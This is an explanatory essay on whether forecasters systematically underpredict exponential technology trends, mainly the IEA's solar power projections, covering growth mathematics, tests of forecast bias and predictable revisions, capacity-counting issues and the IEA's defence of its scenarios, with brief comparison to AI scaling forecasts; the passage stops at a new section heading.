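# Do experts systematically underpredict exponential technology trends? Solar power, genome sequencing and the comparison with AI

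## What does it mean to underpredict an exponential trend?

For two decades, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected much less solar power than the world went on to build. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that AI experts before 2020 underreacted in a similar way to deep-learning scaling, the improvement of neural networks as their size, training data and computing power grow. If the parallel holds, readers of expert forecasts have reason to expect advanced AI sooner than the forecasts state, but if it doesn't, adjusting for it would introduce an error into forecasts that may have been accurate.

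The comparison was already common in arguments about AI when the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote *Predicting AI* (2024). According to Piper, people who expected larger models to keep improving accused sceptics of repeating the IEA's mistake, and the sceptics replied that anyone can extend a line too far. Piper thought that neither side could win the argument by pointing to charts. Whether a forecaster underpredicted a trend depends on what the forecaster set out to predict, how one measures the error, and what the evidence supported at the time.

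### Exponential growth, doubling times and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. With a starting value x₀ and a yearly growth rate g, its value after t years is

x(t) = x₀ × (1 + g)^t

and the time it takes to double is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

A quantity that grows 25% a year doubles every 3.1 years. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives two shortcuts. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives a rough doubling time, and ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. Growth is exponential whenever the percentage rate is constant, even if it is slow. At 2% a year, doubling takes 35 years. Falling costs follow the same formula with a negative g, so underpredicting their progress means forecasting a price that turns out too high.

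On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks like nothing much followed by a wall. A logarithmic scale removes this effect, because equal distances on it stand for equal ratios: the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms turns the growth formula into a straight line,

ln x(t) = ln x₀ + t × ln(1 + g),

and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) makes this point about a well-known chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The chart plots the length of software task, in human working time, that successive models complete half the time. What makes it remarkable is the logarithmic axis, since a straight line there means that task length doubles in a fixed period.

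No physical quantity grows this way for ever. The usual model of what happens instead is the sigmoid, or S-curve, and its simplest version is the logistic function

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, m the date at which the quantity reaches half the ceiling, and k the early growth rate. Long before m, the curve is almost exactly exponential. The growth rate at any moment equals k(1 − x/L), so it shrinks as the ceiling comes closer. The yearly increase is largest at the halfway point and declines from there. An epidemic is the textbook case, since a virus eventually runs out of people to infect. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) concedes that every exponential must end in some such way, and objects only to the habit of assuming that the bend will arrive at the moment the analyst happens to be looking.

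### A worked example

Suppose the world builds 100 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity this year, and a forecaster expects it to build 100 GW in each of the next ten years. Annual additions instead grow 25% a year, about the rate that Piper gives for solar installations. Suppose also that total capacity starts at 500 GW, which is what a long history of 25% growth would have produced.

| Quantity | Flat additions | 25% growth | Ratio |
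|---|---|---|---|
| Additions in year ten | 100 GW | 931 GW | 9.3 |
| Total added over ten years | 1,000 GW | 4,157 GW | 4.2 |
| Installed capacity after ten years | 1,500 GW | 4,657 GW | 3.1 |

All three rows describe the same mistake. Annual additions are the capacity built in a single year, while installed capacity is the total at a given date. That total includes capacity built before the forecast began, which the forecaster could hardly get wrong, so the mistake looks smaller when measured by installed capacity. A critic who wants it to look large will quote additions, and a defender will quote installed capacity. Comparisons between forecasts mean little unless they use the same quantity.

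An error in the starting level stays the same in proportion, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds. Suppose a second forecaster in this example puts the starting level at 80 GW instead of 100 GW but gets the growth rate right. That forecast is 20% too low every year. The flat forecast is also 20% too low in the first year, when the world builds 125 GW, so the first year's result can't distinguish the two. But the flat forecast is too low by a factor of three by year five and a factor of nine by year ten.

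Flat additions appear in real forecasts. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, found in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA raised the starting point of its solar projections each year to match the latest installations, then projected roughly constant additions from there. This amounts to claiming each year that solar has just reached the halfway point of its S-curve, where annual additions stop growing.

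### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

Before calling a projection wrong, we need to know whether it was a forecast, a target or a scenario. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible with all the information available, and distinguishes it from goals, which are what people would like to happen. A target is a goal with a number and a date. A scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions, whether or not its makers believe them.

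The World Energy Outlook (WEO), the IEA's yearly report on the long-range future of energy, consists of scenarios. In the questions and answers that accompany the *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), the agency says that the report "is not, and has never been, a forecast". The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) groups the current scenarios by purpose. Exploratory scenarios start from given conditions and work out where they lead. The Current Policies Scenario, for instance, assumes no change beyond the policies firmly in place, and the agency acknowledges that it tends to show new technologies spreading more slowly than they recently have. Normative scenarios start from a chosen outcome, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and map a route to it.

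Readers often ignore the distinction. *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* criticizes many headlines about the 2025 edition for treating its Current Policies Scenario as a prediction, although the report warned against that. In that scenario, according to a passage quoted in *The Uncertainty Principle* (2025), solar additions average 540 GW a year to 2035, about the 2024 level, after rising tenfold between 2015 and 2024. That rise works out at 29% a year. If solar additions keep growing, the scenario will prove a poor guide to events, but its makers can fairly answer that governments changed their policies.

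The IEA cannot give that answer for all of its figures. *Renewable electricity* (2026), part of its annual renewables report, uses the word "forecasts" for its figures to 2031. These include 3.6 terawatts (3,600 GW) of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). Anyone can compare that number directly with the capacity actually installed. Scoring a scenario first requires checking whether its assumptions came true and, if they did not, working out how much of the gap between the scenario and the outcome they explain.

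### Ratio errors, bad luck and bias

Errors on exponential quantities are best measured as ratios. A miss of 50 GW is half the market in a year when the world builds 100 GW and about a twentieth of it in a year when the world builds 931 GW, so an average of errors in gigawatts mostly reflects the latest years. Percentages have a different defect. A forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but has no limit on how far it can be too high. The logarithm of the ratio,

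error = ln(actual / forecast),

treats a forecast of half the true value and a forecast of twice the true value as equally bad. It also converts into time. At 25% growth, a forecast that is low by a factor of two is one doubling time, or about three years, behind events. Gigawatts still matter to someone who has to plan a grid, but they make a poor yardstick for comparing forecasters across decades or technologies.

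A large ratio error is not yet proof of poor judgement. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, show why. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by an average amount μ plus a random shock n, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the drift from past data, writes down the estimate μ̂, and extends it τ years ahead. The error then has two parts:

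error = τ × (μ − μ̂) + (the sum of the shocks over τ years).

The first part comes from a wrong growth rate and increases in proportion to the horizon, as in the solar example. The second is luck, and its typical size increases with the square root of the horizon. Farmer and Lafond also work out how large the combined error should be when the forecaster has m past yearly changes to learn from. In units of the typical yearly shock, the expected squared error is

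(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

With five past changes, the typical miss is about 1.5 yearly shocks at one year ahead and 7.7 at ten. This calculation assumes no bias towards pessimism or optimism. Even an unbiased forecaster who extrapolates from a short record will sometimes miss by a wide margin ten years out, so one such miss is weak evidence of bias.

A forecaster is biased if their log errors do not average zero over many forecasts. Farmer and Lafond cite a case in which experts were too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three, which chance alone would not easily produce.

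### The test of predictable revisions

Bias can be measured only after the outcome is known, so forecasts about 2040 can't be checked for it yet. Another test can start earlier because it looks at how forecasters revise their forecasts. Let F(t) be the forecast of some fixed event made in year t, and suppose it is the average outcome that the evidence at that date supports. Then the expected value of the next revision, F(t + 1) − F(t), must be zero. If the evidence in year t implied that next year's forecast would on average be higher, the forecaster should have raised this year's forecast. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a statistical test, which forecasts pass if their revisions are uncorrelated with earlier revisions.

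The flat solar forecaster fails this test badly. Suppose the forecaster resets the starting level each year and again projects constant additions. The forecasts for year ten are then 100, 125, 156, 195 and so on up to 745 GW, and the outcome is 931 GW, with each figure 25% higher than the one before. By the fourth or fifth edition, a reader with no knowledge of solar panels could have predicted the next revision. Such predictable revisions are a sign of underreaction, which means changing a forecast by less than the evidence warrants.

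The rule makes upward and downward revisions equally likely only when they are similar in size. People often assume they should always be equally likely, which Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, calls a misconception, because a high chance of a small move one way can balance a low chance of a large move the other way. For example, a solar forecaster might reasonably expect an 80% chance of raising the forecast by 5% next year and a 20% chance of cutting it by 20%, perhaps because growth has stalled. The average revision is then zero, even though most revisions are upward.

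This excuse is limited when forecasts rise by 25% at a time. If a forecast has an 80% chance of rising that much, it must have a 20% chance of falling to zero for the expected change to be zero. Even a forecaster who believed every year that the solar industry had a 20% chance of total collapse would see ten such rises in a row only about 11% of the time. Carlsmith gives the general form of this limit for probabilities: nobody should think it more than 10% likely that their own estimate will later grow tenfold. The same limit applies to any forecast of an average for a quantity that cannot fall below zero. A long run of large upward revisions is therefore strong evidence of underreaction, much stronger than a long run of small ones.

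Forecasters often fail the test. Nordhaus applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of 51 tests showed positive correlation between successive revisions. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 adjustments that major economic forecasters made between 1978 and 1982, and also found that the forecasters absorbed news slowly. Early official estimates of US national output, however, passed the test. Mankiw and Shapiro found in *News or Noise?* that the errors were so large that a first estimate of zero growth left a wide range of possible growth rates on either side. But nobody could have predicted the direction of the later corrections, so the estimates made good use of the data despite being inaccurate.

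A related method compares forecasters' revisions with the errors that remain after them. If forecasters who have just raised their numbers still tend to be too low, they revised too little, and the regression coefficient is positive. A negative coefficient indicates overreaction, as *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) explains. Economists have found overreaction too, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), so slow updating is a common fault but not a universal one.

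A forecaster can fail these tests while reasoning correctly. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021; this is Leland Farmer, not the J. Doyne Farmer of the technology study) simulated forecasters who updated their beliefs about interest rates by the rules of probability but did not know the true model of the economy. When their starting beliefs put too little weight on long-lasting swings, their forecasts were biased and their revisions predictable for decades. When they put too much weight on such swings, they overreacted. They learned slowly because quarterly movements contain little information about the long run. Something similar may apply to a growing technology, since a decade of data gives clear evidence of the growth rate but much less of when growth will slow. This better excuses a forecaster who expected growth to level off some years ahead than one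 who expected it to level off in the current year and repeatedly had to postpone the date.

The last difficulty is deciding how much independent evidence a set of forecasts provides. A few forecasts of one event are a weak test, so Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling forecasts across events. Pooling helps only to the extent that the events provide independent evidence. If ten forecasts are all too low for unrelated reasons, chance is a poor explanation, because ten fair coins all land heads only about once in a thousand tries. If all ten rest on one assumption, they provide only as much evidence as a single forecast. When misses are partly correlated, n misses with an average correlation of ρ carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten misses with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent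 misses.

Forecasts made with different methods can still share the same error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two rules on the same technologies, one that extrapolates cost over time and one that ties it to cumulative production (Wright's law). In the vast majority of cases, the two rules missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Ten editions of an energy outlook that fall short because each assumes flat additions are good evidence that one institution was slow to correct one assumption, but much weaker evidence about experts in general. A string of AI forecasts that were all too low because larger networks kept improving would have the same limitation.

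## How far did official outlooks underproject solar power?

Most people who cite the IEA's record on solar power have in mind a chart by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology. He posted the first version on Twitter in May 2017, according to Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* (2017), and redrew it as new editions of the WEO came out.

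### Hoekstra's chart and Koomey's check

The chart plots the gigawatts of solar capacity added each year. A thick black line shows what the world installed, and each coloured line shows what the IEA projected in one edition of the WEO, starting from about the year of publication. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy’s rapid growth* (2017) reports that the 2017 version draws on WEO data for 13 of the preceding 16 years. The black line curves upwards, while each coloured line branches off it higher than the last and runs roughly flat. In Hoekstra's summary, the IEA had assumed in every edition since 2002 that the solar sector "would hardly grow or even contract". According to an opinion piece in pv magazine USA, actual additions in the first year of most editions already exceeded what the IEA projected for 25 years later.

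Hoekstra's chart uses what was then the WEO's central scenario, not the most pessimistic one in each edition. Koomey, who checked the chart, identifies the source as the New Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments keep their present policies and renew them when they expire. The IEA also published a lower projection, the Current Policies Scenario, in which policies lapse on schedule, and a higher one, the Sustainable Development Scenario, in which governments adopt stronger policies.

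Koomey asked a colleague to plot all three scenarios for the 2017 and 2018 editions. In the 2017 edition, projected annual installations in 2040 were almost twice as high under New Policies as under Current Policies, and in the 2018 edition they were about 50% higher. In both editions, the Sustainable Development figure was roughly double the New Policies figure. New Policies, the scenario Hoekstra used, was therefore the middle case, and the lowest case would have made the IEA look worse. However, Hoekstra's chart plots annual additions, the measure that makes the error look largest.

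### What the IEA projected for 2025

The editions are easier to compare on their projections for a single year, and 2025 is the latest complete year. The world added 664 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to figures from the industry association SolarPower Europe, reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

| Report | Scenario or estimate | Projected additions in 2025 | Actual additions in 2025 | Actual ÷ projected |
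|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEO 2015 | Projection as read by critics | below about 60 GW | 664 GW | more than 11 |
| WEO 2018 | New Policies | about 90–100 GW | 664 GW | about 7 |
| WEO 2022 | Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | below 657 GW | 664 GW | more than 1 |
| Renewables 2025 | Forecast for the current year | almost 600 GW | 664 GW | about 1.1 |

The first row is the least precise because it relies on a reading by the Energy Watch Group, an advocacy group that had published two reports attacking the IEA's treatment of renewables. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reports the group's complaint that the IEA projected annual additions would fall in 2014 and then stay below their 2013 level for the next decade. The 60 GW limit is inferred from later data. Additions rose tenfold between 2015 and 2024, to just under 600 GW, so they were about 60 GW in 2015. The group described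 2015 as a record year, which implies that additions in 2013 were lower.

The New Policies Scenario in the IEA's 2018 World Energy Outlook starts with annual solar additions of around 100 GW. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* reports that they decline steadily to 90 GW in 2035 and grow again only after that. Actual additions grew by about 31% a year between 2018 and 2025. From 2023 to 2025 the world built 1,711 GW, about 17 years' worth at the scenario's pace. For the 2035 projection to be right, annual additions would have to fall by 86% from their 2025 level.

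Stronger climate policy doesn't explain a gap of this size in the IEA's own framework. The Sustainable Development Scenario, which assumed stronger policy, had twice the annual additions of the New Policies Scenario, or roughly 200 GW a year in 2040. SolarPower Europe's growth rates imply that the world added about 244 GW in 2022, eighteen years earlier.

The third row comes from the IEA's most ambitious scenario, in which energy emissions reach net zero by 2050. In the 2022 version, annual solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. The world added more than that in 2025, even though the IEA had designed the scenario as a route to net zero that nobody expected governments to follow closely.

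The last row comes from *Renewables 2025*, the IEA's yearly renewables report, published in October 2025, when most of the year was over. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives the agency's figure as almost 600 GW. A 10% gap in a forecast made that late may only reflect differences in how the two organisations count.

### How good are the counts?

Solar capacity can be reported in direct-current (DC) or alternating-current (AC) gigawatts. The DC rating is the output of the panels under standard test conditions, and the AC rating is what the inverter or grid connection can pass on. Developers increasingly install more panels than the connection can carry, so the DC figure is often higher, and in some plants it is twice as high. China switched to AC reporting in 2022 and reported 277 GW for 2024. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2025), a yearly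 survey from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, converts that figure to about 354 GW in DC terms. It assumes that a fifth of the capacity was small-scale, with equal AC and DC ratings, and that the rest had 1.35 GW of panels for every gigawatt of connection.

Mixing AC and DC figures can make growth look like a decline. Saur Energy's *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026* reports that S&P Global, a market-data firm, expected additions in 2025 to pass 500 GW AC. Compared with a DC count of nearly 600 GW for 2024, that would look like a sharp fall, although additions rose by 12%. SolarPower Europe's figure for 2024 works out at 595 GW, close to Jäger-Waldau's DC count of 597 GW, so SolarPower Europe's 664 GW for 2025 is a DC figure too. The IEA's estimate of almost 600 GW for 2025 also fits the DC counts. It is less clear whether the older WEO projections are in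 AC or DC. But if the 100 GW in the 2018 edition were an AC figure, converting it at China's ratio would raise it to about 128 GW, which would still be too low by a factor of five.

Official statistics also miss some panels. In November 2026 the IEA reported that many developing countries import far more panels from China than their statistics record as installed, according to EcoPortal's *La AIE detecta una brecha masiva entre la importación de paneles solares* (2026). The agency attributes the gap mainly to households and businesses with unreliable power, or none, buying small off-grid systems that governments struggle to count. It also found that traders re-export some of the panels to avoid tariffs, so import figures can't simply replace the official ones.

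The first explanation means that the line for actual figures on Hoekstra's chart is, if anything, too low, but only slightly. The IEA expects almost 80 GW of off-grid solar between 2026 and 2031, two and a half times as much as between 2020 and 2025. That implies about 32 GW for the earlier period, less than 2% of all the solar the world built in the last four years of that period. The undercount can be proportionally larger for single countries. Jäger-Waldau cites an estimate that Pakistan would import more than 22 GW of panels in 2024, and notes that Africa's solar industry association describes its own totals for the continent as underestimates.

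### Thirty years of outlooks

The IEA was underestimating solar growth long before 2015. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig 2017) reports that the agency projected growth in solar capacity of 16–32% a year for 1998 to 2010. Actual growth ranged from 20% to 72% and averaged 38%. The paper calculates that over a decade, growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by 5.7, while growth of 38% multiplies it by 25. A forecaster who halves the growth rate therefore underestimates installed capacity by a factor of 4.4, and installed capacity is the measure that makes forecast errors look smaller.

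Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland compared the projections in every World Energy Outlook published from 1993 to 2022 with later events, including both business-as-usual and normative scenarios. In a column for pv magazine, they report that the IEA projected total energy demand fairly accurately, both for primary energy (the energy in fuels and power sources before conversion) and for final energy (what reaches consumers). The agency's projections for renewables, especially solar, were too low across the editions.

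The IEA's accurate projections of energy demand show that it was not pessimistic about everything, and they rule out a general failure to foresee economic growth. They don't show that its analysts treated solar with any less care than the rest, because demand grows slowly, and halving a slow growth rate produces a much smaller error than halving a fast one. If demand grows 2% a year and a forecaster expects 1%, the forecast is only 9% too low after ten years. In Creutzig's solar example, halving the growth rate made the result too low by a factor of 4.4.

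Lopez, Keiner and Breyer want the IEA to publish a scenario with a fully renewable energy supply by 2050. Their university's models project 63.4 terawatts (TW) of solar capacity in that year, while the highest figure in any WEO they studied is 15.5 TW. Both figures are projections, and nobody can yet say which is closer. The researchers' finding about past editions is better supported, because it comes from comparing published projections with published outcomes and agrees with what Hoekstra and Creutzig found.

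Their own short-range expectation may be hard to meet. They expected the world to start adding 1 TW a year between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3 TW a year during the 2030s. If the world adds 612 GW in 2026, as SolarPower Europe expects, annual additions must then grow by 13% a year to reach 1 TW in 2030.

### Other forecasters

Greenpeace also projected too little solar power, though it had every reason to expect a lot. Its scenarios from 2007 to 2010 were the most optimistic that Creutzig examined, but their growth rates started high and then fell to 24–32% a year, while actual growth stayed higher. The German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the federal government, also projected too little. So hostility to renewables can't fully explain the low projections.

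In hindsight, Greenpeace's growth rates look more accurate than its timing. Jäger-Waldau reports that installed capacity doubled in less than three years up to the end of 2024, which requires growth of at least 26% a year, within the range Greenpeace assumed. Greenpeace expected growth to slow to that range too soon, whereas the IEA's projection of flat additions implied an immediate and much deeper slowdown.

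Climate researchers were cautious too. Creutzig describes a comparison, prepared for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), of scenarios that kept warming below 2°C and had solar power supplying about 5–17% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar already supplies 9%, three times its share five years ago, according to SolarPower Europe. The IPCC scenarios are not fully independent evidence, because modellers often calibrated them to the IEA's.

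Solar market analysts have done better over short horizons. Their forecasts for 2024 ranged from 495 to 628 GW, and the outcome, 597 GW, was towards the top of that range. For 2025, forecasts ranged from a shrinking market to about 700 GW. In a survey published in May 2025, Jäger-Waldau expected growth of around 20%, which would have meant about 716 GW. The outcome was 664 GW, so that forecast was 8% too high.

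The IEA's short-range record in the same period was worse. In spring 2021 it expected additions to pass 160 GW by 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. The figure of 244 GW for 2022 is about 50% higher. Differences in counting are unlikely to explain that much, because for 2020 the IEA counted almost 135 GW and BloombergNEF, an energy market research firm, counted 141 GW, about 4% more.

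BloombergNEF's lead solar analyst, Jenny Chase, thinks the firm's long-range economic model also underprojects solar power. The model has solar supplying just over 30% of the world's electricity in 2050. pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026) reports that Chase expects actual deployment of solar and storage to outpace the model because both have historically beaten forecasts. Her view would be a reason to raise the figure now if it were meant as an average forecast, but it can stand as the output of a model with stated assumptions about coal and gas prices.

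### Could a reader have predicted the revisions?

Testing for predictable revisions requires successive forecasts of the same event. *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) gives the IEA's successive forecasts of how much capacity the world would add from 2022 to 2026 across all renewables, mostly solar and wind.

| Year of forecast | Expected additions, 2022–2026 | Change from the year before |
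|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +37% |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW | +28% |

The IEA attributed the last increase to the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when high fuel prices and new policies in Europe, the United States, China and India made renewables more attractive. Nobody could have foreseen all of that in 2021, but the larger increase, of 37%, came before the invasion. Evans (2021) reports in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that by May 2021 the agency had also raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% within six months, and that its figure for growth in 2021 was nearly 40% above its figure from a year earlier.

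The forecast was still too low after these increases. SolarPower Europe's figures for 2022 to 2025, plus its expectation for 2026, add up to about 2,570 GW of solar capacity alone, while the IEA expected 1,920 GW from all renewables together. If the IEA's figures were in AC terms, the comparable solar total would be around 2,000 GW, which is still higher than its forecast. The IEA raised its forecast twice by about a third and remained too low, so it either underreacted to the evidence or was surprised by good news several times in a row.

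A short run like this one can happen by chance. Under the limit Carlsmith gives, the chance that an outcome will be at least k times an unbiased forecast is at most one in k. The IEA's forecast grew by a factor of 1.76 between 2020 and 2022, which could happen up to 57% of the time with unbiased forecasts, so those two revisions alone are weak evidence of bias. The longer record is harder to attribute to chance. For 1998 to 2010, Creutzig's factor of 4.4 would occur at most 23% of the time with unbiased forecasts. Additions in 2025 were more than 11 times the figure critics read in the 2015 edition, which would occur at most 9% of the time. The 2015 edition came out after the results for the earlier period were known, so the two limits can be multiplied, giving at most about a 2% chance of both.

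These limits apply only to average forecasts, and the strongest numbers come from the WEO, which the IEA does not present as a forecast. The calculation therefore shows that anyone who used the WEO as a forecast would have been badly misled, and could have noticed the pattern by about 2010.

More recent revisions have been downward. In its renewables report of October 2025, the IEA lowered its forecast of renewable growth to 2030, and solar accounted for more than 70% of the reduction. It cut its US forecast by almost half for renewables and by almost 40% for solar, after the US government decided to end tax credits early and restricted projects on federal land. SolarPower Europe forecast 7.1 TW of total solar capacity in 2030, then lowered that to 6.6 TW a year later.

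### The slowdown and the latest projections

Growth in annual additions fell from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe. The association expects additions to fall by 8% to 612 GW in 2026, the first decline in more than 20 years. BloombergNEF also expects a decline, to 640 GW. In 2018, the IEA assumed that additions had stopped growing. If both forecasts are right, that will be true in 2026, but with additions at more than six times the level the IEA assumed.

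Most of the fall comes from China, which installed 382 GW in 2025, 57% of the world total. pv magazine reports that China's installations are on course to drop by 24% in 2026. The same figures imply growth of about 14% in the rest of the world, from 282 to 322 GW. Chinese developers rushed to finish projects before the government replaced guaranteed prices with competitive bidding in mid-2025, so the 2025 total includes capacity they would otherwise have built later. S&P Global expects a steeper drop of about a third in China. In the United States, additions fell by 13.8% in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

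Besides China, the timing of solar output is also a reason for caution. Panels in one region all produce at the same hours, and at midday some grids now have more power than they can use. Spain had 397 hours of negative electricity prices in the first quarter of 2026, more than a third of the daytime hours in those months, according to pv magazine's report on BloombergNEF. SolarPower Europe lists grid congestion and a lack of storage among its reasons for cutting the 2030 outlook, though it denies that the slowdown is structural.

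In the IEA's 2025 WEO, the difficulty of integrating solar power into grids is the main reason additions stay flat in the Current Policies Scenario, as pv magazine reports. The agency had revived that scenario after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*. In the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows governments' declared intentions, solar power grows by 344% by 2035. If 2024 is the base year and panels keep producing as much per gigawatt as they do now, this requires additions averaging about 700 GW a year, only slightly more than the world built in 2025. Additions in the Current Policies Scenario are slightly below the 2025 level, so both scenarios are close to flat.

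The *World Energy Outlook 2026* appeared during a crisis over the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas passes. *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (Evans, 2026) describes the crisis as both a source of "profound uncertainty" and a push towards electricity. Higher fuel prices led the IEA to raise its renewables forecasts in 2022 and could do so again. However, Chase argues that oil prices affect solar power only indirectly because so little electricity comes from oil.

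According to Touriño Jacobo, the agency forecasts 3.6 TW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, with about 2 TW from utility-scale solar and 1.5 TW from distributed solar (rooftop, commercial and off-grid systems). That is 600 GW a year over six years. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) shows that the previous report had the same total for 2025 to 2030, so the expected pace did not change. SolarPower Europe's lower outlook of 6.6 TW by 2030 still implies more than 700 GW a year.

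In October 2025, the IEA expected solar additions to fall to just over 500 GW in 2026, according to TaiyangNews. If the total falls between the forecasts from SolarPower Europe (612 GW) and BloombergNEF (640 GW), the IEA will have correctly predicted that the market would shrink but underestimated additions by as much as a fifth.

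## Why did the solar projections keep falling short?

The IEA rejects the charge that it underestimated solar power and says the criticism misunderstands what scenarios are. In the questions and answers that accompany its 2020 outlook, the agency concedes that wind and solar grew far faster than many of its projections. It says it based the projections on policies that governments had adopted or proposed at the time. Governments then announced stronger policies, which created demand, attracted investment and helped to lower costs. The people who write the outlook "do not play a guessing game of trying to anticipate those changes". The agency gives the example of China, which greatly strengthened its solar targets after 2007.

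Some cases fit this defence well. In 2017 German law still capped solar power at 52 GW, and the government planned to add only 2.5 GW a year, as the energy researcher Volker Quaschning complained in Science Media Center's *Das Photovoltaik-Potenzial wird in Prognosen sehr oft unterbewertet*. Anyone who took that law as given had to project slow growth in Germany, whatever they expected to happen. The large upward revision of 2022 also matches new policies in individual countries. Gabbatiss reports that the IEA raised its forecast for renewables in China by 35% after a new five-year plan, and its forecast for the European Union by 30% after the bloc decided to stop relying on Russian gas.

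### How much can new policy explain?

Stronger policy only doubled solar additions in the IEA's 2018 scenarios, far too little to account for what the world went on to build. Policy may have had a larger effect than the IEA modeled, but that would be an error in the model, so new legislation doesn't excuse the low projections.

Even the scenarios that assumed the most ambitious policies fell short. *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, by RMI, an American think tank that promotes clean energy, compares recent solar deployment with the IEA's original net-zero scenario of 2021. By 2025 the world was installing solar at roughly the rate the scenario had scheduled for 2030, although governments had done much less than it required. Energy efficiency, for example, was improving by less than 2% a year instead of the required 4%.

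Solar power could grow beyond what a net-zero scenario projects, since the scenario can also reach zero with nuclear power, bioenergy or carbon capture. LUT University researchers Lopez, Keiner and Breyer think the 2022 version left too few uses for midday electricity. In their pv magazine column, they point out that it has 3.9 TW of batteries in 2050, against 13.5 TW in their own work, and makes 27% of its hydrogen from fossil fuels. They favour a fully renewable energy system, so they would naturally prefer more batteries and solar power. Still, they are criticizing choices about technology, which missing climate policy can't explain.

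Later policy is an even weaker explanation for errors about the current year. Breyer (2015), in *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?*, noted that the New Policies Scenario published in November 2015 implied average additions of about 34 GW a year, when the industry expected to install at least 50 GW in 2015. No law passed after November could have caused that year's growth. The scenario also assumed that governments would renew their existing policies, yet it projected that annual additions would fall by about a third. Koomey found the same contradiction in later editions. If policy caused the growth, keeping the policy should have sustained the growth.

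In *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), the IEA's chief energy economist, Tim Gould, writes that the Current Policies Scenario and the Stated Policies Scenario have always included assumptions about technical barriers as well as policy. The first assumes slow progress in overcoming those barriers, and the second assumes faster progress. A scenario can therefore fall short without any change in policy if its makers were too pessimistic about grids, finance or the speed of installation.

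### Did the agency's forecasts lean the same way?

The IEA also publishes five-year forecasts, which, unlike its long-range scenarios, are meant as predictions. Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, compared the editions from 2013 to 2016 and found that, as in the long-range scenarios, annual additions drop in the first year and then stay roughly level. After a record 153 GW of new renewable capacity in 2015, the agency forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Growth figures in the IEA's 2021 report imply that additions over the preceding five years averaged about 190 GW a year, more than 40% above the forecasts for 2017 and 2018.

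The 2021 report was further off. In it, the IEA projected that the world would add about 305 GW of renewables a year between 2021 and 2026. The agency counted about 800 GW of additions in 2025, including 605 GW of solar, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Because both numbers come from the IEA, differences between AC and DC counting are unlikely to explain the gap.

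Evans's comparison also helps to separate the effects of policy from those of cost. Over the four editions, the IEA's forecasts for 2018 rose for solar and fell for hydropower, while those for wind fell and then recovered. Evans attributes the decline in hydropower to delayed projects and the recovery in wind to the extension of a US tax credit. The change for wind fits the IEA's defence, because the extension was a new policy. The solar forecasts, however, rose largely because costs kept falling faster than the agency expected.

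The IEA knew its forecasts might be low. In 2015 it began publishing an "accelerated case" alongside the main one, which showed what could happen if governments removed certain obstacles. But by May 2021, Evans reports, the main forecast for wind and solar had risen above the accelerated case from six months earlier. Part of the reason is that the agency had expected the pandemic to hurt the industry more than it did.

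So policy explains part of the record, but not the low forecasts, the low net-zero scenarios or the errors about the current year.

### Old prices and slow learning

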